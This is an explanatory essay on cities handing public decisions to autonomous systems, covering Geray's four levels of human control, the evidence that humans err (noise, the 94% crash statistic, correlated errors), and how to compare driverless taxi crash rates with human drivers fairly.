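# Handing public decisions in cities to autonomous systems

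## Establishing what is being handed over

Cities depend on a great many small official decisions. An engineer sets how long a traffic light stays green, an assessor decides how many hours of help an older resident needs, and a clerk grants or refuses a permit. City governments, and the state and national authorities above them, now give some of these decisions to machines and software. Supporters expect quicker and cheaper services with fewer mistakes. Critics ask who will be responsible for any remaining mistakes, and whose priorities the software will follow. Geographers and planners have studied the practice under several names, including the smart city, urban artificial intelligence (AI) and the autonomous city.

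Anyone judging a proposal needs to know which decision it would hand to a system, and how completely. This is harder to establish because people often use "automated", "autonomous" and "AI" interchangeably.

### Automated and autonomous systems

An automated system follows fixed rules that people set in advance. For example, a traffic signal on a timetable turns red at the same point in its cycle whether or not anyone is waiting. An autonomous system senses conditions, then chooses and takes actions within set limits without a person approving each step. A signal controller that measures congestion and adjusts the green time is autonomous in this sense. *Autonomous cities and AI* (Geray, 2026), a guide from the United Nations initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), uses nearly the same two examples to distinguish automation from autonomy. It treats them as parts of one continuum.

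As Geray points out, a city can run an AI model without having an autonomous system if people make all the decisions. A rule-based control system can have limited autonomy without advanced AI.

Masdar City, a planned settlement in Abu Dhabi, has had both kinds of vehicle. *Urban Artificial Intelligence* (Cugurullo, 2020) describes the driverless pods that the developer introduced in 2009. They run at up to 40 km/h on an underground level, following a line of sensors in the floor, and can detect nothing else. When Cugurullo asked a manager what would happen if he stepped in front of one, the manager said it "would run over you". The designers therefore walled the level off from pedestrians. About ten years later the developer brought in a shuttle with cameras and lidar (laser ranging), which drives on open streets among people and other traffic and picks its own route. Cugurullo's source for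 these abilities is the manufacturer, Navya, not an independent test.

### Capability and authority

A system's capability is what it can do, while its authority is what people allow it to decide. Delegation means giving a system the authority to make a decision, rather than having it advise the person who makes it.

A system's capability and the amount it decides without a person don't have to rise together. The Masdar pods have almost no capability, yet no person steers them or brakes for an obstacle. A timetabled signal determines who waits at three in the morning with no official nearby. Dubai offers the opposite case. Its electricity and water authority announced in 2017 that it had taken on five robots as staff, which looked futuristic but made no decisions. *Urban robotic experimentation* (While, Marvin and Kovacic, 2020) reports that they only explained to customers how to use a new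 service platform.

A machine's sophistication is a poor measure of how much a city has given up. Geray's model divides an autonomous system into five parts: sensors, interpretation of what they pick up, decision-making, the devices that carry out the decision, and a module that learns from results. A city can hand over some of these and keep the rest. If cameras read number plates and software matches them against a list of drivers who have paid for parking, but an officer still decides whether to issue a fine, the city has handed over only the looking and the matching. If the software also issues the fine, the city has handed over the decision too, even though it may have bought no new equipment.

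### Four levels of human control

Geray sorts systems by what a person still does while the system runs, and scores the levels from 1 to 4. He gives no real city as an example of any level, so the examples have to come from other sources.

With a *human in the loop* (level 1), the system advises and a person makes each decision. Some US police forces use Palantir's predictive software this way. According to *Vettori di intelligenza artificiale urbana verso nuovi orizzonti ontologici* (Cugurullo and Palmini, 2026), the software predicts where crime will spread and who will be involved, and officers then act on those predictions.

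With a *human on the loop* (level 2), the system decides and acts while a person watches and can step in. Geray regards this as the standard transitional stage for robots and other physical AI in public places, and says the monitoring link must be fast enough for the person to intervene in time. Suppose a flood barrier closes automatically based on its own river forecast, and a duty engineer watching a screen can stop it. If the barrier takes one minute to close and the picture arrives two minutes late, the barrier will already be shut when the engineer sees it start to move.

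A *human in command* (level 3) sets the goals and limits but takes no part in single decisions. San Francisco's rules for pavement delivery robots come close to this. While and colleagues report that from December 2017 a company could apply for a permit to run up to three robots, with no more than nine in the whole city, and that the city confined them to industrial zones. Officials set those limits but did not approve each delivery. The level depends on whose control is being described. A company might have had its own employee watch each robot, and then the city was in command while the company was on the loop.

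With a *human out of the loop* (level 4), the system decides and acts, and no one monitors it or can step in during operation. Geray wants the most rigorous testing before launch for such systems, along with legislation on liability and auditing. The Masdar shuttle is at level 4 if it is fully "unsupervised", as Cugurullo describes it. If an operator were stationed at a stop button in a remote control room, the shuttle would be at level 2, however well it drove.

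Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart because no one takes part in individual decisions at either level. The most sensible reading is that at level 3 the people in command can still tighten the limits or halt the service while it runs, whereas at level 4 they have to wait until it stops. A proposal that uses either label should state what a person can change and how quickly. Geray calls the four levels a simplification and invites cities to use finer ones.

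He also holds that decision-making authority in a city "cannot be fully delegated to automated systems" and that human judgement has to work alongside them. His reason is that a city, unlike a self-driving car, has no single bounded objective, because it contains many groups with competing priorities. This is slightly at odds with a scale whose top level has no human intervention. Perhaps he means that a single system may run without people but a whole city may not. He does say that cities should not assume the highest level is the best one.

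Geray works for Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital government agency, and chairs U4SSC, although the guide carries a notice that its opinions are his own. According to While and colleagues, Dubai has had official targets of automating 25% of transport and turning 25% of its police force over to robots by 2030. Geray's caution deserves some credit because it comes from inside a government with such ambitious plans. But he asserts it as a principle and offers no cases of cities that delegated too much and suffered for it.

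### One score for a whole city

The guide's appendix turns the levels into a questionnaire with four questions on sensing, three on decision-making and two on learning. Each gets a mark from 0 (the system lacks the feature) to 4 (human out of the loop). This mixes capability with authority, because a system could get top marks for gathering and combining data on its own without deciding anything. The most important question for delegation is probably whether the system changes its own objective, meaning the quantity it maximises or minimises, such as total vehicle delay.

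Geray then suggests that a city may combine the scores of its systems into one figure, using a plain or a weighted average. If system *i* has score *s* and weight *w*, the city's score is

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

with larger weights for services such as energy, water and public safety, whose failure would spread. Here are two invented cities that use the same weights.

| Service | Weight | City A | City B |
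|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Traffic signals | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Building permits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Library loans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **1.8** | **1.8** |

In City B, a person either makes the decision or watches and can step in for every service on the list, whereas in City A nobody can intervene in the water supply while it runs. Yet both cities score 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8, which looks like fairly close supervision. Doubling the weight on water raises City A's score only to 30 ÷ 13, or about 2.3, which a reader would still take to mean that people are on the loop.

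Geray warns that a decent average can coexist with weak governance in a critical service, and he asks cities to publish risk profiles and written findings beside the number. The average also treats the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but losing the power to intervene is surely a bigger change than gaining a machine that acts under supervision. A council would learn more from a list of every service at level 3 or 4 than from the average.

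### How authority passes

*The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) stresses that people's political decisions put AI systems in a position to decide. Some of those political decisions are much easier to notice than others.

The most visible way to hand a public decision to an autonomous system is to change the law. San Francisco banned street robots in 2017 after complaints about surveillance and crowded pavements, but allowed them by permit before the year ended. In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an executive order opening selected public roads to driverless testing, a state decision that cities there had to accept. Such rules are written and dated, and someone has the power to repeal them.

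A city can also hand over authority through a purchase contract. Caprotti, Cugurullo and colleagues (2024), in *Why does urban Artificial Intelligence (AI) matter for urban studies?*, note that private ownership of the technology gives firms more influence over how a city governs, and that the software keeps changing after installation. Two years after signing, a city may therefore be running a different system from the one it bought, because the supplier changed a threshold in an update. This is an inference from how the industry works, not a finding about particular contracts, but any council can check its own contracts for who may change the decision rules and whether the supplier has to give notice.

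An override is a person's power to replace the system's decision in a particular case, and removing one is even easier. If the city with the flood barrier cut the engineer's night shift to save money, the barrier would move from level 2 to level 4 at ten each evening, even though the software had not changed and no one had voted on autonomy. The change might be recorded only in a staffing budget, or not at all.

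In the last route, staff stop questioning the system's output, which leaves no paperwork. The nearest evidence comes from policing. Cugurullo and Palmini, drawing on the sociologist Sarah Brayne's ethnographic research in US police stations, report that many officers believe Palantir's predictions and then seek out and arrest the people the software has marked as suspects. Officially, these officers make every decision. The research, as Cugurullo and Palmini report it, does not show that officers were once sceptical and later stopped questioning the software, or how often they would have identified the same people without it. It does suggest that a level 1 label is a poor guide to who decides in practice.

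### The idea of the autonomous city

In an early article on the subject, published in 2020, Cugurullo argued that AI was starting to take over urban services and urban government from people. He based the argument on ten months of fieldwork in Abu Dhabi and 43 interviews, and called the result the autonomous city. The AI he described included driverless cars, robots, and "city brains", large platforms that manage traffic and potentially much else. By 2023 Cugurullo and colleagues had added software agents, such as the programs that decide who qualifies for a mortgage, and had defined the autonomous city more precisely as a space where various AIs perform social and managerial functions that people used to perform, "in an unsupervised manner". They called the wider trend AI urbanism and contrasted it with the older smart city, in which officials make the decisions using information from sensors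 and dashboards.

Geray uses the same phrase more loosely, for a city whose systems are autonomous "to varying extents" while public institutions stay in charge. Many cities already meet that definition, while possibly none meets Cugurullo's. In *The governance of artificial intelligence in the "autonomous city"*, Cugurullo, Barns and colleagues (2023) concede that completely autonomous cities might be far off but argue that the problems they pose have already arrived. In the newest version of the concept, Cugurullo and Palmini describe three shifts away from the smart city: from monitoring the present to predicting the future, from counting things to explaining them, and from repeating set actions to acting without supervision.

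Only the last of these is about authority. A system that predicts and explains may still be advising someone, but this literature tends to conflate those abilities with authority. For example, Cugurullo and colleagues' article on AI urbanism describes predictive policing programs that identify suspects "for themselves". The literature is more useful for raising questions than for measuring how far any city has gone. In Masdar, the developer takes a share of the revenue when a technology it has tested goes on sale. Cugurullo thinks this commercial interest, and not only better service for residents, explains the switch from pods to shuttles, since many countries wanted driverless vehicles.

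### What three cities hoped to gain

While and colleagues looked at such motives directly, using documents and 40 interviews carried out between 2017 and 2019 (21 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 14 in Japan and 5 in Dubai). They concentrated on robots on pavements and in public spaces, and did not study driverless cars or drones.

In San Francisco, start-ups rather than city hall pushed for delivery robots, because they wanted real streets to test them on. After its ban, the city hoped to support innovation while keeping its pavements safe and walkable. Suburbs such as Redwood City and San Jose accepted the robots more readily because they had wider pavements and fewer pedestrians.

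Tokyo's experiments were part of a national strategy. The Japanese government wanted robots to help with an ageing population, a shrinking workforce and rising medical costs, and to strengthen an export industry. It planned to showcase the robots in Tokyo at the Olympic Games scheduled for 2020, while much of the testing took place in special zones in other cities.

Dubai's government wanted efficient, tightly managed services and less dependence on migrant labour, and it hoped to attract foreign technology firms. It went furthest in the language it used to describe automation. In 2018 its health authority opened what it called a "fully autonomous" centre for the medical tests that work-visa applicants must take. The description is promotional and leaves unclear who decides when a result is doubtful.

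While and colleagues concluded that all three programmes were still small and consisted more of vision than of application, with little debate about who would lose by them. Their fieldwork is at least seven years old, so it is useful as a record of hopes but not as a description of these cities today. Those hopes had little to do with human error. Dubai did expect automated transport to reduce road deaths, but the hopes were mostly about industry, labour supply and prestige. Yet Caprotti and colleagues find supporters of urban AI promising to remove "error-prone, fallible humans" from decisions. A city may adopt a system for one reason and defend it for another, and the two reasons need different evidence.

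### The questions a proposal must answer

The order matters, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. Which decision changes hands, who settles it now, and by which route does the authority pass?
2. How often do those people get it wrong? The answer is the human baseline, the measured performance of the people whose decisions the system would replace.
3. If the system drives vehicles, does it do better than human drivers under comparable conditions?
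4. What objective does the system pursue, and who chose it?
5. If it allocates care, can it take account of needs that its questions miss?
6. Is this a kind of municipal decision that the law and ordinary fairness allow a machine to settle?
7. Which of the four levels of control applies, and can a person really use an override in the time available?
8. Who answers for a wrong decision, and for a correlated error, meaning a mistake repeated across all similar cases because one system decides them all?
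9. Do the gains exceed the costs in a trial? A trial can begin with shadow running, in which the system produces decisions that have no effect and the city compares them with the decisions people take.
10. What result would justify the handover, and what later result would reverse it?

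## Testing the claim that people make too many mistakes

Supporters of handing city decisions to autonomous systems often begin by arguing that people make too many mistakes. In *Free Flowing* (Li, 2019), a *Beijing Review* article, Min Wanli of Alibaba Cloud said that City Brain, the platform his company had supplied to manage traffic in Hangzhou, saved the city from relying solely on human experience, "which is often unreliable and fragmented in urban management". Min had a commercial interest in this claim, and the article gives no figure for how often Hangzhou's traffic staff had been wrong.

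Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who now make a decision get some share of cases wrong.
2. The system would get a smaller share wrong.
3. So the system should make the decision.

Nobody disputes the first line, but it proves nothing on its own. Testing the second requires measuring the error rates of both people and the system on the same kind of cases. Even with both measurements, the third line follows only if an error does the same harm wherever it occurs, the people removed were doing nothing else of value, and no cheaper change would have reduced mistakes as much.

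Some supporters go further than line 3. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a paper on how people and robots interact, cites a 2017 argument by Sparrow and Howard that society should ban people from driving once driverless vehicles are safer than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver could be safer than a driverless car that meets this standard.

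### The comparison with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022) present the most careful legal version of the argument in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. Critics call government algorithms complex, opaque and prone to bias, and Coglianese and Lai reply that government already runs on algorithms, in the loose sense of steps that lead to a result. Some of these are in officials' heads, where memory limits, fatigue and racial prejudice distort them. Others are procedures for deciding in groups, which suffer from groupthink and free riding. Software should therefore be compared with these officials rather than with a perfect judge.

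*Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of the article in The Regulatory Review, repeats one researcher's estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. It doesn't explain what counts as failure, so the estimate is no use as a baseline for a permit office. It also mentions that in early 2022 the federal tax service still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's returns to process. Min made a similar point when he said that watching all of City Brain's video would take 150,000 police officers working around the clock. Without software, most of that video would go unwatched. The backlog and the amount of video may be good reasons to want software, but they don't show that people judge badly.

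Coglianese and Lai's conclusion is much weaker than line 3, and a city that cites their work to show that machines should generally decide has misread it. They want officials to decide case by case and prove an improvement each time. *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal body that advises agencies on procedure), sets three preconditions. The agency must be able to state its objective with mathematical precision, the task must recur often enough to supply plenty of data, and the data must keep up with changes in the world. Coglianese also considers the test that US courts use for fair procedure, which weighs accuracy, cost and the private interests at stake. Because software is usually cheaper and the private interests are the same either way, the result would often depend on which option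 is more accurate. He thinks that is too narrow, and recommends a longer checklist that includes the effects on the people who receive the decisions.

### Officials who decide like cases differently

Human error comes in two forms. Bias pushes decisions in one direction, as when assessors routinely give too few hours of care. Noise is scatter: different officials, or one official on different days, decide like cases differently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein devoted their 2021 book *Noise* to the second kind. They use a standard statistical identity to add the two together:

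average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a resident needs 10 hours of help a week, and three assessors give her 8, 12 and 13. Their average is 11, so the bias is 1 hour. The answers lie 3, 1 and 2 hours from that average, so noise² is (9 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 4.7. Adding the squared bias of 1 gives a mean squared error of about 5.7. A formula that gave 11 hours every time would have the same bias but no noise, so its squared error would be 1. It would remove more than four-fifths of the error, even though its answer is no more accurate than the assessors' average.

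Consistency is the best reason to expect software to beat officials, because a fixed program gives the same answer to the same inputs. Sunstein argued in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture he revised for the Blog of the APA, that algorithms are likely to improve accuracy across a wide range of settings. He added that algorithms, no less than people, have great difficulties.

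Coglianese's example of noise comes from federal disability benefits. A 2011 study looked at the fifteen busiest judges in one Dallas office of the Social Security Administration. One granted fewer than 10% of claims and another more than 90%. Three judges granted no more than 30%, and three others more than 70%.

If the two judges at the extremes saw a similar mix of claimants, the gap alone implies a great deal of error. Suppose half of the claimants deserved the benefit. The first judge would then have wrongly refused at least 40% of the people he saw, and the second would have wrongly paid at least 40%. A different share would lower one judge's minimum error rate and raise the other's, but their average error rate would still be at least 40%. The same reasoning gives an average error rate of at least 20% for the six judges in the two groups of three. The agency disputed parts of the study,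 and these bounds don't hold if the judges had very different caseloads. They also cover only judges at the ends of the range in one office, so they don't show how often a typical judge makes mistakes.

A consistent formula can still be inaccurate. One that gave the resident 7 hours every time would have no noise but a squared error of 9, which is worse than that of the three assessors. A city can measure noise cheaply by asking several assessors to decide the same thirty files without conferring. It doesn't need to know the right answers to do this, but it does need them to find the bias.

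### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found in favour of the formulas. Typically, researchers give an expert and a formula information about the same people, then check how well each predicts an outcome such as a diagnosis or success in a job. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 such comparisons and concluded that the formula almost always predicts at least as well as the expert.

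The advantage of formulas over experts is more impressive for its regularity than for its size. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts it at about 10% on average in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Aegisdottir (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a 13% gain in the most stringent set. If experts get 70 cases in 100 right, a formula with a 10% advantage would get 77 right if the gain is relative, or 80 if it is in percentage points. That gain is worth having, but at least 20 people in 100 would still get a wrong answer.

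The main counter-evidence comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic scoring rules, across 13 conditions. In 36 of them (78%), doctors and rules missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rule missed fewer in only two comparisons, and in both it wrongly flagged more healthy people. Sanders and colleagues think such differences mostly reflect where each method sets its threshold for calling someone ill.

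Software that approves more claims in a benefits office will wrongly refuse fewer people but also pay more people who don't qualify. Whether it "makes fewer mistakes" depends on how many wrongful payments the city considers as bad as one wrongful refusal, which statistics can't determine.

Newer machine-learning systems have done better in some fields. Coglianese cites software that classified images of skin lesions more accurately than board-certified dermatologists, and automated underwriting that predicted mortgage defaults better than human underwriters. In both fields, judgments can eventually be checked against laboratory results or missed payments. Many city decisions can't be checked this way. Nobody finds out later whether a resident needed ten hours of care, so software described as more accurate at setting hours may only agree more closely with past assessors.

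### Where the 94% figure comes from

The most famous statistic in this argument is the claim that human error causes 94% of road crashes. The usual source is a two-page statistical summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (NHTSA, 2015).

Between July 2005 and the end of 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample that NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash, they worked out what the vehicle was doing beforehand and which event made the crash imminent, such as a car leaving its lane. They then recorded, normally once per crash, a "critical reason", which was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain leading up to the crash. They attributed it to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle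 in 2% and to the environment in 2%. In the other 2%, it was unknown.

According to the summary, the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from the survey files that illustrates the reason for this warning. A woman driving a 1993 Toyota Camry downhill around a bend in the rain ran into standing water about 6 mm deep, spun across the road and hit a utility pole. The investigators recorded her rear tyres, which had no tread left, as the critical reason, and listed the wet road and driving too fast for the conditions as associated factors. Because each crash is assigned only one critical reason, this one counts as a vehicle failure. A small change in the coding would have made it a driver error. In either case, the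 headline figure would not reflect the poor drainage.

The method also makes some causes hard to see. Investigators didn't inspect the vehicles in detail, so they mostly found defects visible from outside. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. A low number is to be expected, because the method identifies the last failure before a crash and a road engineer's mistake comes years earlier.

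People ignored the warning. A Maine resident supporting a state bill on vehicle inspections argued that inspections do no good, and submitted the summary as evidence that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. The survey had barely inspected the vehicles, so it was weak evidence for his argument. In Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, a road-safety campaign group, called the figure a myth that draws attention away from badly designed roads and high speed limits. She is right about how people misuse it, although the survey can't show what share of crashes better roads would prevent.

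Studies before the survey reported similar numbers. Stanford CIS (2013), the university's Center for Internet and Society, lists a 1980 British study that found human error or impairment to be the main contributory factor in 95% of crashes, and a 2001 US study in which driver behaviour "caused or contributed to" 99%. Drivers clearly do make mistakes before most crashes. But nearly every crash involves a driver, so the more loosely a study defines the driver's contribution, the closer its result gets to 100%.

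Even if the 94% figure were perfectly accurate, it couldn't support line 2 of the argument, because it measures the share of failures that people cause rather than how often people fail. If clerks decide every permit application, they are responsible for 100% of the wrong decisions, whether they get one in a thousand wrong or one in three. To compare drivers with driverless cars, a city needs crashes per mile for both on similar roads, and fleets now supply such data.

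### How many crashes driverless cars might prevent

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, reanalyzed the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). They read the case files for every driver-related factor, rather than only the last one, and sorted the factors into sensing, predicting, planning, execution and incapacitation. They asked which crashes a driverless car would avoid just by seeing better and never being drunk or asleep.

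The researchers estimated that about a third of crashes could be prevented. Sensing errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitation for 10%. The other 67% could remain. Many of those involved errors in planning (41%), execution (23%) or prediction (17%), figures that overlap because one crash can have several factors. Speeding played a part in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

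The estimate depends on some generous assumptions. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers assumed every vehicle would drive itself, the sensors would work perfectly, nothing would malfunction and no new kinds of crash would occur. But they also assumed that the cars would take the same risks as people do. Supporters can fairly answer that manufacturers don't have to copy human speeding. *Autonomous Vehicles* notes that they can program a car to obey every speed limit.

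A chart in IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) attributes 61% of crashes to poor driving decisions, which together with the 23% and the 10% makes up the familiar 94%. On the institute's assumptions, driverless cars might therefore prevent anything from a third of crashes to nearly all of them, depending largely on whether they drive more cautiously than their passengers would like. Mueller and colleagues expect safety and passengers' preferences to conflict, and they want designers to put safety first. Press reports that gave the one-third figure as a forecast didn't mention that it depends on how cautiously the cars drive.

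The survey was also limited to crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance and left at least one vehicle needing a tow. Drunk and drowsy driving are surely more common in the hours it missed, so the 10% figure for incapacitation may be too low.

### Errors that move elsewhere

When a city hands an official's decision to an autonomous system, people still choose what the system should predict, supply its data and keep it running. They can make mistakes at each stage.

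*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design mistake, in which an algorithm predicts something other than what its makers want to know. A recommender system, for example, predicts what people will click, but its makers want to know what people like, and people often click without thinking. People can make the same mistake without software. Coglianese recalls that US regulators once judged medicine packaging by how well it resisted children. Adults struggled with the caps and left the bottles open. The regulators had set the wrong target, so every bottle that met it had the same fault.

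Mistakes can also enter through the data. Hertwig (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, points out that algorithms don't get tired or bored, but that a developer might build a disability-benefit system from past decisions. A system built from the Dallas judges' decisions would have roughly averaged them, removing the noise between the judges but keeping any bias they shared. Coglianese cites studies suggesting that some black applicants for these benefits do worse than white applicants, and a system could learn that pattern too.

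Maintenance is probably just as important. An autonomous system can have a dirty camera or an out-of-date map, much as the Camry had bald tyres. The National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time* says aviation has had trouble with automation that failed, automation that suited its human users badly, and situations that the designer had not anticipated. Airlines still employ pilots, although they have had decades to work on these problems in an environment much simpler than a street.

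Defenders have a good reply on bias. Coglianese suggests that a biased algorithm may be easier to correct than officials' prejudices. An agency that finds a fault in its software can correct it once for everybody, whereas retraining a thousand judges takes years and may not work. This helps only if the agency looks for faults and can change the software.

Supporters of automation also answer the complaint that nobody can see inside an algorithm by arguing that human minds are opaque too. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* is a parody that applies the usual demands on algorithms to human minds. It notes that nobody can inspect all the "training data" that formed a person, and describes experiments in which people under hypnosis learned to feel disgust at arbitrary words, then later made up reasons for the judgements that the disgust had produced.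 An official's written reasons may be no more accurate, but they give an applicant something to dispute, which a score alone doesn't.

### Failures that people prevent

Crash statistics count the times drivers failed but leave out the times they prevented a crash, such as when a child ran into the road and the driver avoided them. Scientific American gives the example of a truck coming the wrong way down a road. A person would swerve onto the shoulder or speed up, breaking a rule to avoid a crash, whereas a self-driving car might stop and wait. The example is hypothetical, and a software update might fix the problem.

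Office records also leave out errors that staff catch and fix. A clerk may notice that an applicant has ticked the wrong box, phone her and correct the form, and the file then shows an ordinary approval. If software replaces the clerk and refuses the application, the city has a new error that it could not have predicted from the old baseline. Some of the office's own mistakes also go unrecorded, because many people who are wrongly refused never complain. The true human baseline could therefore be better or worse than the official one. In shadow running, staff can examine each case where the system and the clerk disagree, and find out how often the clerk's phone call changed the outcome.

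People may also value being heard by a person. In an essay presented in The Living Library's *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese writes that an automated state might be smarter and more accountable but less empathic. He adds that nobody should overstate the empathy of existing bureaucracies.

### Better tools and clearer rules

If people do make too many mistakes, delegation is one remedy, but the same evidence often supports a milder one. Kuncel (2013), who studied predictions of performance at work and in education, observes that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it into a decision. That suggests dividing the work between a person and a formula. An assessor would visit the resident and record what she finds, and a published formula would convert her findings into a number of hours, which she could change if she gave a reason. The city would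 get much of the consistency and keep a person involved in the decision. How much of the formula's accuracy it kept would depend on how well she judged when to depart from the result.

Noise is even simpler to reduce. If two assessors judge each case independently and the city averages their answers, noise² halves. In the care example, the squared error drops from 5.7 to about 3.3, although the city pays for two visits. Written guidance with worked examples would cost less and might do as well.

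The driving data are also consistent with remedies other than full automation. NHTSA commissioned the crash survey to help evaluate crash-avoidance technology, which includes devices that assist a driver. Of the critical reasons investigators assigned to drivers, 41% were recognition failures, such as inattention. Automatic braking could prevent some of those crashes with a person still driving, and lower speed limits would make many of the rest less deadly. Supporters of full automation may still be right that it would save more lives, but they have to compare it with these measures, not only with current roads.

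### When one group gets all the errors

Line 3 also assumes that errors are interchangeable, which can hide who is affected by them. In an invented example, a city decides 10,000 applications for home care each year, and 1,000 of the applicants have a rare condition that changes what they need. Human assessors get 10% of cases wrong at random. A system gets only 6% wrong, but all its errors affect people with the condition, because its questions miss the symptoms that matter.

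| | With the condition (1,000) | Everyone else (9,000) | All cases (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 100 wrong (10%) | 900 wrong (10%) | 1,000 wrong (10%) |
| System | 600 wrong (60%) | 0 wrong (0%) | 600 wrong (6%) |

The system makes 400 fewer errors overall. It prevents 900 errors among most applicants but adds 500 among people with the condition, whose risk of an error is now six times as high. This is correlated error, which an average can't reveal. Coglianese, who generally favours automation, acknowledges the problem. He writes that if a more accurate system made more of its mistakes about members of a racial group that had already suffered discrimination, it might be neither meaningful nor justifiable to measure the gain and the loss in the same units.

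Correlated errors also last longer. Suppose the city reassesses everyone annually and nobody's needs change. With random errors, the chance that assessors get the same person wrong three years running is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so this happens to about 10 people in 10,000. The system gets the same 600 people wrong every year.

Appeals can reverse the result. If everyone wronged by an assessor gets a fresh decision from another assessor, who also errs 10% of the time, only 100 of the 1,000 errors remain. If the system reviews its own decisions, all 600 of its errors remain. The assessors then leave fewer errors than the system even if only 45% of the people they wronged appeal. If a person hears the appeals against the system instead, and everyone it wronged appeals, only 60 errors remain, fewer than the assessors' 100.

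The defenders' best answer is to divide the cases. If the city sends the 1,000 people with the condition to assessors and lets the system decide the other 9,000 cases, it makes about 100 errors in total, far fewer than either would make alone. But the city would have to know in advance who has the condition, and the system's questions don't detect it. The city could check a random sample of 200 decisions by hand and expect to find about 12 errors, all in cases of people with the condition, but a reviewer would notice the pattern only if the files recorded the condition.

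The example also favors human assessors by assuming that their errors are spread evenly. Assessors who all trained from the same handbook might misjudge the rare condition too. If 400 of their 1,000 errors already fell on that group, the system would raise the group's error rate from 40% to 60%, a much smaller harm than a rise from 10%. A city that had measured only the overall human error rate couldn't tell which situation it was in.

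## Comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of an autonomous system taking over from people in cities. US operators have to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven, so a city can test the claim that they make fewer mistakes than the drivers they replace.

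### The decisions that pass to the company

When a city allows driverless taxis on its streets, a company's software decides how fast to go, when to give way, and whether to squeeze past a double-parked van. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 4 automation, meaning that the vehicle does all the driving without supervision, but only under set conditions, such as in a particular area or type of weather. SAE's levels are unrelated to Geray's four levels of human control.

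According to Waymo, a car in a challenging or uncommon situation can contact a remote employee for more information. The employee advises, but the car makes the decision, which reverses the usual arrangement with advisory software. On Geray's scale the company is in command, since it chooses where the cars run and can take the whole fleet off the road.

In a driverless fleet, a single program now makes the driving decisions for every car, which thousands of separate drivers with different habits used to make. City officials never made these decisions, so they aren't giving up any of their own.

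Crashes involving cars that need a driver's supervision should be counted separately from those involving driverless cars. In October 2026, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Drivers using that mode must watch the road and be ready to take over, so the crash is evidence about people supervising machines, and a city shouldn't use it to judge taxis with nobody at the wheel.

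### How to make the comparison fair

Dividing reported crashes by miles driven doesn't give a fair comparison between driverless vehicles and human drivers, because the two groups report different things. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that, until a rule change in 2025, federal crash data had to include a driverless car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those crashes.

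Researchers start by choosing an outcome that is recorded in much the same way for driverless vehicles and human drivers. Waymo uses crashes that injure anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that cause a serious injury or death. This leaves out many minor collisions. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

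Crash rates for driverless and human-driven vehicles must also use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That comes to 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right baseline is 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashed cars per million miles would look worse than human drivers if compared with 1.9, although it was doing better.

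The human data also need to come from similar roads and places. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It can't match the time of day, since the human mileage data are annual averages.

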